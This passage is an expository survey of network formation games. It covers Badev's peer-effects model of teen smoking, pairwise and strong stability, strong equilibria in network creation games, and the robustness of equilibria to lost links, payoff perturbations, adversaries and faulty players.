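How quickly the process approaches the long-run distribution does depend on $k$. Badev calculates the speed for the case in which all payoffs are zero, so that every choice is a coin toss. In the long run, the remaining distance shrinks at each step by the factor

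$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{n}\left(n - 1 + \frac{n-k}{n-1}\right).$$

With ten students, this is about 0.989 at $k = 2$ and 0.9 at $k = 10$. Halving the distance takes about 62 steps at $k = 2$ and 7 at $k = 10$.

The formula gives the probability that nobody reconsiders a particular link in a given step, if only one student controls the link. This fits the 2017 version, where nominations are one-sided. In the later version either friend can reconsider a friendship, so friendships are reconsidered more often. For ten students the factor is then about 0.978 at $k = 2$ and falls to 0.9 at $k = 6$. It stays at 0.9 for larger $k$ because only the student herself can reconsider her behaviour, and she gets a turn once in ten steps on average.

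A larger $k$ also makes each step harder, because the student has to compare $2^k$ combinations of behaviour and links, which is 4 at $k = 2$ and 1,024 at $k = 10$. By Badev's formula, halving the distance takes about 250 comparisons at $k = 2$ and 7,000 at $k = 10$, so small steps would take less work overall.

Badev's estimation procedure avoids this problem by drawing one alternative at random and accepting or rejecting it according to the change in $P$. According to Badev's *Supplement to "Nash Equilibria on (Un)Stable Networks"* (2021), three quarters of the steps use $k = 2$ and the rest use a random $k$ between 2 and $n-1$. Badev includes the larger steps because Bhamidi and co-authors showed in 2011 that processes that change only a few links at a time can converge very slowly. Badev has no formula for the speed of convergence when payoffs are not zero, which is the case that matters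 for real schools.

### The smoking study

Badev published the model in *Econometrica* in 2021 and estimated it with data from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, a survey of US students in grades 7 to 12 in 1994–95. The sample has 1,342 students from five schools. Badev split the largest school by grade, which gave eight networks of 110 to 234 students. A student counts as a smoker if she smoked on at least one of the past 30 days, and 41% did.

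Each student could name up to five male and five female friends. Two students count as friends only if each named the other, so students have 0.97 friends on average. In the 2017 version, Badev reported that about 35% of nominations were mutual, and that students' smoking was statistically significantly related only to that of mutual friends.

We can't calculate the probability of an observed network directly from the formula for $\pi$, because the sum in the denominator has $2^{n(n+1)/2}$ terms, or $2^{55}$ for just ten students. Badev therefore used a Bayesian method that compares the data with simulated networks. The table shows some of the estimates.

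| Factor | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Smoker in the household | +14 points on the probability of smoking |
| Mother finished high school or college | −5 points |
| Grade 9 or above | +16 points |
| Friendship between two smokers | +5 points |
| Friendship between two non-smokers | +4 points on the probability of not smoking |
| Different sex | −72% on the probability of friendship |
| Different grade | −89% |
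| Different race | −39% |

The estimated peer effect is not much stronger between smokers (5 points) than between non-smokers (4 points), though Badev concludes that it is substantially stronger. The difference is significant at the 1% level, but the test compares simulated draws from the two estimates, and with tens of thousands of draws even a tiny difference would be significant.

The estimate that being Black lowers the probability of smoking by 31 points is also hard to interpret, because the baseline probability is only 18%. If the estimate has the same meaning that the supplement gives for the household effect, the probability would fall below zero.

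Some conclusions changed between versions. In 2017 Badev found that students disliked sharing friends. The later estimates have the opposite sign, and a shared friend makes a friendship much more likely among students above grade 9. The later version has different friendship costs and counts only mutual friendships, so the finding seems to depend on the model's setup.

Simulated schools match the real ones well on smoking and on who is friends with whom, but not on the number of friendship triangles per student, which is 0.066 in the data. The median simulated network has 0.023, but a few extremely dense networks raise the mean to 7.7. *Tractability and Phase Transitions in Endogenous Network Formation* (2023) describes sudden jumps between sparse and dense networks in models with the same kind of long-run distribution. Badev's dense networks may be an example of this.

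### Simulated policies

Badev used the estimated model to predict the effect of raising cigarette prices from their average of $1.67 a pack. The table shows the predicted fall in the smoking rate, in percentage points.

| Price increase | Students can change friends | Friendships fixed | Estimated without friendship data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 60 cents | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
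| 100 cents | 10.3 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 160 cents | 14.3 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

When students can change friends, more of them quit at once because they can leave friends who still smoke, but when friendships are fixed, each student who quits puts more pressure on the friends she cannot leave. The first effect is slightly larger in the simulations, so fixing the friendships lowers the predicted response by 6 to 12%, somewhat less than the 15% in Badev's text. Leaving out friendship data altogether changes the predicted response much more.

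The second simulation starts with an all-white school and an all-Black school, where 32.9% and 4.5% of students smoke. If the schools exchange half their students, the rates become 17.0% and 16.8%. Most of this change comes from moving students between the schools, but the overall rate also falls, from 18.7% to 16.9%. All the simulated students come from one school, the only racially balanced one in the sample, and Badev presents the result as only suggestive.

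In the third simulation, a campaign stops a random group of students from smoking, and their friends can quit too or end the friendship. Reaching 3% of students cuts smoking by 2.6 percentage points, twice the 1.3 points expected without peer effects. Reaching 50% cuts it by 27.0 points, 1.3 times the expected 21.1. The 2017 version reported a multiplier of about five, so this result, too, depends heavily on the details of the model.

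An experiment by Carrell and co-authors at the US Air Force Academy, which Sadler and Golub discuss, gives better evidence that friendships respond to policy at all. Earlier data suggested that weaker cadets would do better in groups with more strong cadets, but when the researchers formed such groups, the weaker cadets did worse. Friendships between weak and strong cadets had become much less common. Sadler and Golub's explanation is that cadets of middling ability hold a group together, and replacing too many of them with strong cadets splits it in two.

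Friends may also smoke alike because they were already similar in ways the survey did not record. Badev outlines how to add such hidden traits to the model but leaves open whether the data could identify them. *Estimating Peer Influence in Multilayer Networks* (2026) uses parents' smoking to try to separate influence from similarity. It finds that a student smokes on 0.47 more days when her friends smoke on one more day on average, and on about 0.35 more days when her classmates do. These estimates support the existence of peer effects, but they are in different units from Badev's and don't test his equilibrium condition.

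### When a friendship is worth more to one side

The low share of mutual nominations suggests that many students value a friendship more than the other person does. If so, the need for consent can stop a student from making her best choice, and the game may have no potential function. An equilibrium may then exist for small $k$ but not for large $k$.

For example, three students (players 1, 2 and 3) might each want exactly one friend. Player 1 prefers player 2, player 2 prefers player 3, and player 3 prefers player 1. A player gets 2 if their only friend is their favourite, 1 if their only friend is the other student, 0 with no friends and −1 with two. If only players 1 and 2 are friends, the outcome is 2-stable. Player 2 would rather be friends with player 3, but at $k = 2$ he cannot befriend player 3 and drop player 1 in the same move, and having two friends would make him worse off.

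At $k = 3$, player 2 can drop player 1 for player 3, who accepts because she has no friends. Player 3 then leaves him for player 1, who then leaves her for player 2, and the cycle repeats. If there are no friendships, any two players gain by forming one, and a player with two friends gains by dropping one. The game therefore has no 3-stable network. Sadler and Golub, whose general model doesn't require a potential function, also have to add conditions to guarantee that a stable outcome exists.

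Researchers can estimate preferences without a potential function if they can observe the same people choosing repeatedly. In *Resource Sharing on Endogenous Networks*, Solimine and Boosey (2021) had groups of four play 15 rounds of a game in which players chose how many of their 20 tokens to share and with whom. In the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, nobody shares. Players did share, however, and they reached better results when they could see who had shared with them. Solimine and Boosey estimated each player's choices directly from one round to the next, so preferences could include a wish to return favours even if no single function $P$ could represent everyone's payoffs.

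## Groups that build and cut links together

A link usually needs the consent of two people, so a condition that covers only one player's moves can leave out the simplest change to a network. In Roger Myerson's 1991 model, each player names the others she wants to link with, and a link forms when two players name each other. If nobody names anyone, no player can create a link alone, so the empty network is a Nash equilibrium however valuable the links would be.

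Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, proposed pairwise stability, which lets two players add a link together. Strong stability extends this to larger groups. A coalition can add any links among its members and cut any links they hold, including links to outsiders. (A k-stable network equilibrium also allows several links to change at once, but they must all belong to one player.)

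### Three traders

*Building social networks under consent* (Gilles, 2019) gives an example of a small trading network that is pairwise stable but not strongly stable. Each of three traders receives one unit of good X or good Y with equal probability. A trader who ends up with $x$ units of X and $y$ of Y gets a value of $\sqrt{xy}$, so one good is worthless without the other. Traders connected by a path form a market and split the cost of its links equally. The table shows what each trader in the market can expect if a link costs 0.52.

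| Links | Value from trade | Share of link costs | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.250 | 0.260 | −0.010 |
| two | 0.354 | 0.347 | 0.007 |
| three | 0.354 | 0.520 | −0.166 |

The empty network is pairwise stable because a first link would make both traders it connects worse off. But if all three traders act together, they can build two links at once and all gain. The network with two links is strongly stable, since each trader gets less in any network with a different number of links. The same is true whenever a link costs between 0.5 and about 0.53.

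### Two versions of strong stability

Bhaskar Dutta and Suresh Mutuswami's 1997 version counts a deviation only if every member of the coalition gains, which corresponds to the strong condition. Jackson and van den Nouweland, in *Strongly stable networks*, also count deviations in which at least one member gains and none loses, which corresponds to the super strong condition.

The two versions can disagree about which networks are stable even with three players. Suppose two players get 1 each if the link between them is the only link in the network, and all other payoffs are zero. A network with only a link between players 1 and 2 is strongly stable in Dutta and Mutuswami's sense, because both already have the highest possible payoff and player 3 cannot change the network alone. It is unstable in the other version, because player 2 can replace player 1 with player 3, who gains while player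 2 loses nothing. No network in this game is stable in that version.

Jackson and van den Nouweland show that it is enough to look for strongly stable networks when connected players share the value they create equally. If such networks exist, they are exactly the efficient ones, meaning those with the greatest total value. When a network's value depends only on its shape, this is because every player in a strongly stable network must receive the highest value per head that any group can achieve. A group that can achieve this value will break away unless all its members already receive that much, and any other group of the same size could do the same. In the three-player example, not everyone can receive this much because only two players can be in a pair.

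Existence is also equivalent to a non-empty core in a related cooperative game, meaning that the total value can be divided in a way that no coalition could improve on by itself. Pairwise stability does not guarantee efficiency. The traders' empty network is inefficient, and Jackson and Wolinsky found that sometimes no efficient network is pairwise stable.

### The network creation game

In the network creation game, which Fabrikant and co-authors introduced in 2003, links don't require consent. A player can buy a link to anyone for a price $\alpha$, and everyone can then use it. Her cost is

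$$c_i = \alpha\,|s_i| + \sum_{j \ne i} d(i,j),$$

where $|s_i|$ is the number of links she buys and $d(i,j)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from $i$ to $j$. If there is no path, her cost is infinite.

Andelman and colleagues found most of the conditions under which this game has a strong equilibrium. Janus and de Keijzer (2018), in *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games*, found the remaining conditions for link prices below 2. In every case, each link has only one buyer.

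| Price α | Strong equilibria |
|---|---|
| below 1 | the complete network only |
| exactly 1 | networks in which everyone is within two links of everyone else and the missing links contain no cycle |
| between 1 and 2, three players | every star |
| between 1 and 2, four players | a ring in which each player buys one link |
| between 1 and 2, five or more players | none |
| 2 or more | every star, and possibly other networks |

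A star has one central player with a link to each of the others, who have no links among themselves.

### Why prices between 1 and 2 cause trouble

At these prices, a link is not worth buying if it brings its buyer closer to only one player, but it is if another player pays for a second link that does the same. Suppose $\alpha = 1.5$ and the outer players of a star have each bought their link to the centre. Three of them can form a triangle by each buying one link. Each pays 1.5 and gets one step closer to two others, a net gain of 0.5.

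Once the triangle exists, each of the three players gains by dropping the link she bought. She saves 1.5 and adds only 1 to her distances, because she can still reach the other player through the centre. After all three have dropped their links one after another, the star is back, and building the triangle is profitable again.

This conflict rules out a 3-strong equilibrium with six or more players:

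1. Nobody can be more than two links from anyone else, since buying a direct link would then save at least 2.
2. There cannot be three players with no links among them, because they would buy a triangle.
3. There cannot be a triangle either. Andelman and colleagues show that one of its members could drop a link and add only 1 to her total distance.
4. Among any six players, there are always three who are all linked to one another or three with no links among them. This is a standard result in graph theory, so steps 2 and 3 cannot both hold.

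With five players, the only network that avoids both patterns is a ring. Its five missing links form a second ring, and if each player buys one of them, everyone pays $\alpha$ and saves 2. Janus and de Keijzer generalise this to any cycle of missing links when $\alpha$ is below 2.

The five-player ring withstands smaller coalitions if each player buys the link to the next. To gain, a player must either receive more links than she buys, or buy two and receive two. A coalition of fewer than five players either has too few links for every member to gain or produces a network that is too sparse. The ring is therefore 4-strong but not 5-strong.

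For any number of players, some network resists every coalition of two. One example is the star in which the outer players buy the links. If two outer players add a link between themselves, the one who buys it pays more than 1 to reduce her total distance by 1. If she replaces her link to the centre with the new link, her total distance does not fall.

### Stars and other trees

At prices of 2 or more, the triangle no longer benefits its members. If an outer player keeps her link to the centre, buys $x$ new links and receives $y$, she pays $\alpha x$ and saves $x + y$. She can gain only if she receives more links than she buys, which cannot be true of every member of a coalition. A longer argument covers players who drop their link to the centre.

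Andelman and colleagues proved that the star is strong when the outer players buy all the links, and conjectured that it is strong no matter who buys them. Janus and de Keijzer proved the conjecture. They also found strong equilibria that are not stars, for prices of at least $2n$. In one with 22 players, a central player buys links to five others. Four more players each buy a link to the centre and links to three other players, a different three for each. At such high prices, nobody can gain by buying more links, so a coalition can only rearrange the links it already pays for, and no rearrangement helps all its members.

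It is unknown whether there are strong equilibria other than stars at prices between 2 and $2n$, or whether any strong equilibria contain cycles at prices above 2. One candidate is the Hoffman–Singleton graph, a network of 50 players with seven links each. Janus and de Keijzer call it a strong equilibrium in a footnote, but they prove only that it is a Nash equilibrium. It cannot be strong at prices above 3, because each player buys three or four links and all 50 would gain by switching to a star in which nobody buys more than one.

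### Whether repeated improvements settle

Players might not reach a strong equilibrium even when one exists. Janus and de Keijzer show that for every price, there is some number of players for which profitable coalition moves can form a cycle.

In a game with three players and a link price of 0.5, suppose player 3 buys a link to player 1, who buys one to player 2. Player 1 is in the middle and has a total cost of 2.5, while player 2's cost is 3 and player 3's is 3.5. Players 2 and 3 can both gain by deviating together, with player 2 buying a link to player 3 and player 3 dropping her link to player 1. Player 2 is then in the middle, and her cost falls to 2.5. Player 3's cost falls to 3, and player 1's rises to 3.5. The two players at the ends can deviate in the same way again, and the original network returns after three rounds, counting the first.

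These players could have reached a strong equilibrium by buying the missing link. At prices of 1 or less, Janus and de Keijzer prove that some sequence of improvements always leads to one. For prices from 2 up to $n/2$, they prove this only when the players start from a tree. Their sequence has two stages:

- Choose a player whose removal would leave no connected group with more than half the players. Everyone without a link to her buys one. Each buyer gets closer to at least $n/2$ players, which is worth more than the price.
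- The players then drop all their other links. Each dropped link saves at least 2 and adds 1 to its buyer's distances, and the result is a star.

No one yet knows whether such a path exists from every starting network at prices above 2. Even where one exists, self-interested coalitions have no particular reason to follow it.

### Navigable small worlds

Some network models let players choose a general rule for forming links instead of individual links. Yang and Chen (2014), in *A Game Theoretic Model for the Formation of Navigable Small-World Networks*, place players on a grid, with $k$ now denoting its dimension. Player $u$ chooses a number $r_u$, and her chance of linking to someone at distance $d$ is proportional to $d^{-r_u}$. At $r_u = 0$ she links to everyone with equal probability, and higher values favour nearby players.

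If everyone chooses $r = k$, the result is the navigable network. Jon Kleinberg had shown that people in this network can pass a message quickly to a distant stranger by always forwarding it to the contact closest to the target. In Yang and Chen's game, a player's payoff is the average distance of their contacts, raised to a power that can differ between players, times the probability that a contact links back. On a large enough grid, the game has only two Nash equilibria: the navigable network and the random network, where everyone chooses $r = 0$.

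Two neighbours can both gain by leaving the random network together. On a 100 by 100 grid, a player in the random network has contacts at an average distance of 50, and the chance that a contact links back is 1 in 10,000. If the power is 1, her payoff is 0.005. If she alone switches to $r = 2$, her payoff falls, because her contacts are closer but no more likely to link back. If she and a neighbour both switch, their average distance falls to about 14, but the chance of a returned link rises to about 28 in 10,000. Each then gets about 0.04, eight times as much as before.

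The navigable network is a super strong equilibrium for coalitions of every size. Yang and Chen prove that any player who chooses a different $r$ gets less than in the navigable network, whatever everyone else does. But the equilibrium is not strictly 2-resilient, because a player can concentrate her links nearby to help a neighbour at her own expense.

This stability depends on the payoff formula. Yang and Chen first tried a payoff based on how quickly messages reach other players, but their simulations led to the random network. The results also require a large grid. In their calculations, the equilibrium value of $r$ on a two-dimensional grid was 2.3 with 100 players and reached 2 only with a million.

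### Links of varying strength

Pairwise stable networks don't always exist when every link is either present or absent, because a series of improvements can lead back to the starting network. Philippe Bich and Lisa Morhaim showed that they do exist, under standard conditions on payoffs, if links can have any strength between 0 and 1. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (Fixary, Castera and Laraki, 2026) extended this result to groups of any size and to players with limited time.

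In one model of network formation, each possible group $e$, such as a team writing a joint paper, has a strength $x_e$ up to some maximum. The strengths of all the groups a player belongs to cannot add up to more than her budget. A network is coalitionwise stable if, for each group separately, no member gains by lowering the group's strength and no increase within the members' budgets benefits them all. Such a network exists whenever payoffs are continuous and each member's payoff is quasi-concave in the group's strength.

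Coalitionwise stability is much weaker than strong stability, because only one group's strength can change at a time. Suppose a researcher has one unit of time to divide between two co-authors. Time with the first is worth 3 per unit to her, time with the second is worth 1, and each co-author wants as much of her time as possible. If she spends it all with the second, the outcome is coalitionwise stable. She loses if she only cuts her time with the second, and she has no spare time to give the first. Yet she and the first co-author would both gain if she moved her time from the second to the first.

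Fixary and colleagues also test whether a stable network depends on an exact tie. They require every group to have at least a tiny strength and every player to leave a little of her budget unused. A network passes the test if it is the limit of networks that are stable under these restrictions, as the restrictions shrink to zero. At least one network passes under the same conditions on payoffs as before.

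In one of their examples, researcher 1 can work with researcher 2 on project $e$ and with researcher 3 on project $f$. The payoffs are

$$u_1 = -\tfrac12 x_e x_f - x_f^2, \qquad u_2 = x_e, \qquad u_3 = x_f.$$

Researcher 1 will not work on $f$. When $x_f = 0$, she is indifferent about $e$, so every value of $x_e$ is stable. But if she spends even a little time on $f$, she wants to reduce $e$ as far as possible. Only the network with no collaboration passes the test.

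Under a second test, a group's strength must stay stable, without being adjusted, when the other groups' strengths change slightly. Sometimes no network passes. In another example, two researchers both want to put $x_e = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 x_f$ into their joint project, while a third wants $x_f$ to be zero. The only stable network has $x_e = \tfrac12$ and $x_f = 0$. It passes the first test because the best value of $x_e$ approaches $\tfrac12$ as $x_f$ shrinks, but it fails the second because $\tfrac12$ is slightly too much whenever $x_f$ is above zero.

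## Equilibria that survive lost links or shifted payoffs

In the network models so far, players change links deliberately. Links can also fail by accident, and payoffs can shift for reasons outside the game. Either may give a player a reason to deviate from what used to be an equilibrium. We can measure an equilibrium's robustness by counting how many links it can lose or by finding the smallest change in payoffs that breaks it.

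### Losing links in Schelling games

Around 1970, Thomas Schelling modelled residential segregation by placing people of two types on a graph. *Equilibria in Schelling Games* (Kreisel, Boehmer and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which each player's payoff is the fraction of her neighbours of her own type, or zero if she has no neighbours. Every node has an occupant, so nobody can move alone, but any two players can swap places. A placement is a swap-equilibrium if no swap benefits both players.

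An equilibrium is $r$-edge-robust if it remains an equilibrium after the loss of any set of at most $r$ links. Its edge-robustness is the largest such $r$. The definition has to include smaller losses because losing more links can restore stability. For example, every placement is an equilibrium when no links are left.

A swap-equilibrium can break only when links between players of the same type are lost. When a link between players of different types fails, both players have a larger share of their own type among their neighbors, and their positions become no more attractive to the other type.

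Suppose six players live in a row, four of type A and two of type B. The order AABBAA is a swap-equilibrium. If the link between the first two players fails, the second player's only neighbour is a B, so her payoff is 0. She can then swap with the fourth player, which raises her payoff to ½ and his from ½ to 1. The edge-robustness of this equilibrium is therefore 0.

The order AAAABB survives the loss of all five links. Whichever links are lost, only the fourth and fifth players can have a neighbour of the other type, and if they swapped, neither would have a neighbour of her own type.

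Adding a link between the two ends of the row makes this second equilibrium fragile. If the link between players 1 and 2 then fails, player 1's only neighbour is player 6, a B. She can then swap with player 5, which raises her payoff from 0 to ½ and his from ½ to 1. Kreisel and colleagues prove that every swap-equilibrium on a cycle has this weakness if there are at least two players of each type.

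The table shows the range of edge-robustness on different graphs, assuming at least five players of each type and grids of at least four by four.

| Graph | Least robust equilibria | Most robust equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle | 0 | 0 |
| Path | 0 | all links |
| Grid | 0 | 1 |
| α-caterpillar | α | all links |

On a grid, the two types can each occupy one half, with a straight border between them. A player at the end of the border has three neighbours, two of her own type. If she loses her link to one of these two, her payoff is ½, and no swap would give her more than ⅓. If she loses both links, her payoff is 0 and she can gain by swapping with a player elsewhere on the border.

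An α-caterpillar is a row of hubs with leaves attached, where a leaf is a node with only one link. Each hub's leaves outnumber its neighbouring hubs by at least α. If every leaf has the same type as its hub, a player on a hub who loses α links still shares a type with at least half of her remaining neighbours, unless she has none left. Swapping with a player on another hub would not give her more than half. Any swap-equilibrium in which some leaf differs in type from its hub survives the loss of any number of links.

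Kreisel and colleagues also ask how many players can leave before an equilibrium breaks. The bounds are the same except on complete graphs, where everyone can leave. A complete graph stays complete when players leave, and every placement on it gives all players of a type the same payoff. Losing a link removes this symmetry. On a complete graph with three players of each type, everyone gets ⅖. If a link between two A players fails, each of them drops to ¼. If one of them then swaps with a B player, both gain, with the A player getting ⅖ and the B player ½.

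### The margin of robustness

Payoffs can also change while the links stay in place. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games*, define the margin of robustness of a pure Nash equilibrium as the size of the smallest payoff perturbation that destroys it. (Strictly, it is the infimum, since a perturbation of exactly that size may only create a tie.) A perturbation can change any player's payoff from any outcome, and its size is the largest of these changes. In a finite game, the margin of an equilibrium $x^*$ is

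$$\mu(x^*) = \tfrac12 \min_i\ \min_{y_i \neq x_i^*} \big[u_i(x^*) - u_i(y_i, x^*_{-i})\big].$$

The expression in brackets is what player $i$ would lose by switching alone to $y_i$. The factor of ½ appears because a perturbation can both lower her equilibrium payoff and raise her payoff from switching, so each needs to change by only half that loss.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player gets 0.2 from mutual defection and 0 from cooperating alone. The margin of mutual defection is therefore 0.1. (Arditti and colleagues leave out the ½ when they apply their formula to this game.)

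The margin doesn't always help to choose between equilibria. Suppose access to a good is worth 1 to each player, who can provide it at a cost $c$ between 0 and 1 or use a neighbour's for free. In equilibrium, a player who uses a neighbour's good would lose $c$ by providing her own, and a provider would lose $1-c$ by stopping. The margin is half the smaller of these two losses in every pure equilibrium.

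### Coordination and anti-coordination

Arditti and colleagues apply the margin to coordination games with two actions. A player gets 1 for each neighbour who matches her and, in their version, −1 for each who doesn't. The anti-coordination game reverses these payoffs.

When a player switches, her successful links (those that add to payoffs) fail and her failed links succeed. If she has $s$ successful and $f$ failed links, switching lowers her payoff by $2(s-f)$, so the margin is the smallest value of $s-f$ among the players.

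In the coordination game, no links fail when everyone chooses the same action, so the margin is the smallest number of neighbours any player has. No other equilibrium has a larger margin, since $s-f$ cannot exceed a player's number of neighbours. The outcomes where everyone chooses the same action also have the highest potential.

In the anti-coordination game, the equilibrium with the highest potential may have the smallest margin. Arditti and colleagues give an example with seven players. These ten links reproduce their numbers: 1–3, 1–4, 2–4, 3–4, 3–6, 4–5, 4–7, 5–6, 5–7 and 6–7. The table shows $s-f$ for each player in two equilibria.

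| Players choosing the first action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Potential | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 6, 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The potential is the number of successful links minus the number of failed ones. Players 1, 3 and 4 form a triangle, as do players 5, 6 and 7. With only two actions, at least one link in each triangle must fail, so the potential cannot exceed 6. The first equilibrium reaches this maximum, but player 1 is indifferent because she has one successful and one failed link, so even a tiny payoff change in favour of her other action makes her switch. The second equilibrium has a lower total payoff, but no player is indifferent.

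The second equilibrium also tolerates more lost links. In the first, if the link between players 1 and 3 is lost, player 1 switches because her only remaining neighbour, player 4, has chosen the same action. In the second, every player has at least one more successful link than failed ones, so losing any single link gives no one a reason to switch. Losing two links can, for example if player 3 loses her links to players 1 and 6. The two equilibria therefore have edge-robustness 0 and 1, the same as their margins.

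The two measures can also differ. When everyone chooses the same action in the coordination game, the equilibrium survives the loss of every link, because nobody has a neighbour who chose differently. But its margin is only the smallest number of neighbours any player has, and it falls to zero once a player loses all her links.

### Coalitions and lost links

An equilibrium can withstand deviations by every coalition and still fail when one link is lost. The anti-coordination game is a Max-k-Cut game with two colours, up to a rescaling of payoffs, so its outcomes with the highest potential are strong equilibria. The first equilibrium in the seven-player example is one of these outcomes, but it stops being an equilibrium if the link between players 1 and 3 is lost.

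Conversely, an equilibrium that survives any loss of links need not be strong. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma over a single link and get nothing if the link fails. Mutual defection is not 2-strong, but it is an equilibrium while the link exists and remains one without it, since the players' actions then make no difference.

In the Schelling game on a complete graph, no rearrangement changes anyone's payoff, so every placement is strictly resilient to coalitions of any size that exchange places. But losing one link is enough to make a swap profitable.

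### Building a network that will lose a link

*The Price of Anarchy for Network Formation in an Adversary Model* (Kliemann, 2012) studies a game in which players build a network and an adversary then destroys exactly one link. The players know the probability that each link will be the target. Each player minimizes α times the number of links she buys, plus the expected number of players she will be cut off from. Distances don't matter, unlike in the standard network creation game.

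Two very different networks can be equilibria at the same link cost. Suppose there are 21 players, each link costs 3, and the adversary picks a link at random.

- **Star:** The central player buys all 20 links. An outer player loses contact with all 20 others if her own link fails, and with one if another link fails. On average she loses 1.95 contacts, so an extra link at a price of 3 is not worth buying. The central player cannot drop a link, because the cost of a disconnected network is infinite.
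- **Cycle:** Each player buys the link to the next. No single failure cuts anyone off. A player who dropped her link would save 3 but would be at the end of a path, where a random failure would cut her off from 10.5 players on average.

The total cost is 100 in the star and 63 in the cycle, which is the cheapest possible network at this price. Players may therefore fail to protect themselves even when protection would be cheaper for the group. For any adversary who treats players in equivalent positions alike, Kliemann proves that both networks are equilibria when

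$$2 - \frac{1}{n-1} \le \alpha \le \frac12 \left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Such prices exist whenever there are at least nine players.

If players can buy links without consent, the price of anarchy (here, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost) stays below a constant however many players there are. This holds for both an adversary who picks a link at random and a "smart" one who picks a link whose loss separates the most pairs of players.

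The rules for forming links matter more when the adversary is smart. *The Price of Anarchy in Bilateral Network Formation in an Adversary Model* (Kliemann, 2013) shows that when a link requires the consent of both players and each pays α, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to $n$ for the smart adversary at any fixed α above 2, but remains bounded for the random adversary if α is above ½.

### When distances matter too

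*On Selfish Creation of Robust Networks* (Chauhan, Lenzner and colleagues, 2016) studies a game in which each player minimizes what she pays for her links plus her expected total distance to the others after a random link fails. If any single failure could split the network, her expected distance would be infinite. Every equilibrium network must therefore stay connected after the loss of any one link, which rules out the ordinary star.

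Players can instead buy two parallel links between the same pair. A "double star", in which the central player has two links to each of the others, is an equilibrium if

$$\alpha \ge 1 - \frac{1}{2n-1}.$$

An outer player who buys a link to another outer player reduces the distance between them from 2 to 1, unless the new link is the one that fails. With the new link, the network would have $2n-1$ links, so her expected benefit equals the right-hand side.

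The double star survives the loss of a link, but a coalition can sometimes break it. With ten players and a link price of 1.5, three outer players gain by linking to one another in a triangle, as they do in the ordinary star. Each link has a 1 in 21 chance of failing, which lowers each player's benefit only from 2 to about 1.90.

Protection against failures can also lead to more links than necessary. A cycle needs only $n$ links to survive any single failure, while a double star has $2(n-1)$. When links are very expensive, the double star costs almost twice as much as the cycle in a large network. Chauhan and colleagues show that the excess cannot get much worse at such prices, because a network that survives any single failure has at most $2(n-1)$ links whose loss would leave it vulnerable to the next failure.

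Players who improve their networks one at a time may never reach an equilibrium. Chauhan and colleagues describe a game with ten players and a link price of 10.3 in which only one player can gain at each step, and only in one way. After six moves, the players are back at the original network.

### Attacks that spread between players

An attack can remove players instead of links. *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, 2025) studies a game in which players buy links and can also buy immunity. An attacker then infects one player without immunity, and the infection spreads along links between players without immunity, destroying everyone it infects. Each survivor's payoff is the number of survivors she is connected to, including herself, minus what she paid.

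One type of attacker tries to minimise the survivors' connections, measured by the sum of the squares of the sizes of the remaining groups. A player may then want to buy a link to someone who is certain to be destroyed. In one example, the attacker's best target is a single player whose loss would leave player $i$ in a group of two. If $i$ buys a link to a member of another group, the best target becomes that member's group of seven. The attacker destroys all seven, but $i$ is left in a group of 11 instead of two, so she would pay almost 9 for the link.

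Such attacks do little harm to total welfare in equilibrium. Without an attacker, any equilibrium network with links has a total welfare of $n^2 - O(n)$, which falls short of $n^2$ by at most a constant times $n$. Doubez and colleagues prove the same bound for this attacker, for one who infects as many players as possible, and for one who attacks at random. The result requires at least one link and one immune player. The empty network can also be an equilibrium, but its welfare is only of order $n$.

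Doubez and colleagues construct an attacker who does much more damage and can limit welfare to order $n$ even in an equilibrium with links and immune players. On any given network, this attacker can do no more harm than one who minimises welfare directly, so the greater damage must come from the networks that players build in response to the attacker.

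## Faulty players, mediators and contracts

A player can harm the others by not behaving as the equilibrium assumes. Her computer may have failed, she may have misunderstood the game, or she may want something that her stated payoffs leave out. Halpern gives the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network whose users had no selfish reason to share. Almost 70% of them shared nothing, but the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Strong equilibrium and related concepts don't protect the other players from unexpected behaviour, because they concern only what the deviators gain.

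### Resilience and immunity

An outcome $a$ is t-immune if no group $T$ of at most $t$ players can lower the payoff of anyone outside it. For every such group and every joint deviation $b_T$,

$$u_i(b_T, a_{-T}) \ge u_i(a) \quad \text{for every } i \notin T.$$

Resilience means that deviators do not gain, and immunity means that the other players are not worse off. Halpern illustrates the difference with a game in which $n$ players sit at a bargaining table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. When everyone stays, all the players get the highest payoff in the game, so the outcome is strictly k-resilient for every $k$. But it isn't even 1-immune, because if one player leaves, the others get 0.

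This matters more as the number of players grows. Suppose each player leaves by accident with probability 1%. With ten players, someone who stays has an expected payoff of about 1.83. With 70 or more, her expected payoff is less than the 1 she would get by leaving.

If everyone leaves, each player gets 1, which is half of what she would get if everyone stayed. But she keeps that 1 whatever the others do, so this outcome is t-immune for every $t$. It is also k-strong for every $k$ below $n$, because nobody can get more than 1 unless all $n$ players stay.

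Abraham and colleagues combine the two protections. An outcome is a (k,t)-robust equilibrium if it is t-immune and there are no separate groups $K$ and $T$, of at most $k$ and $t$ players, with a joint deviation $b$ such that

$$u_i(b_{K \cup T}, a_{-(K \cup T)}) > u_i(b_T, a_{-T}) \quad \text{for every } i \in K.$$

So the coalition $K$ must be unable to profit whatever the players in $T$ do, even with their help. A (1,0)-robust equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. (Replacing "every" with "some" gives the version based on strict resilience.)

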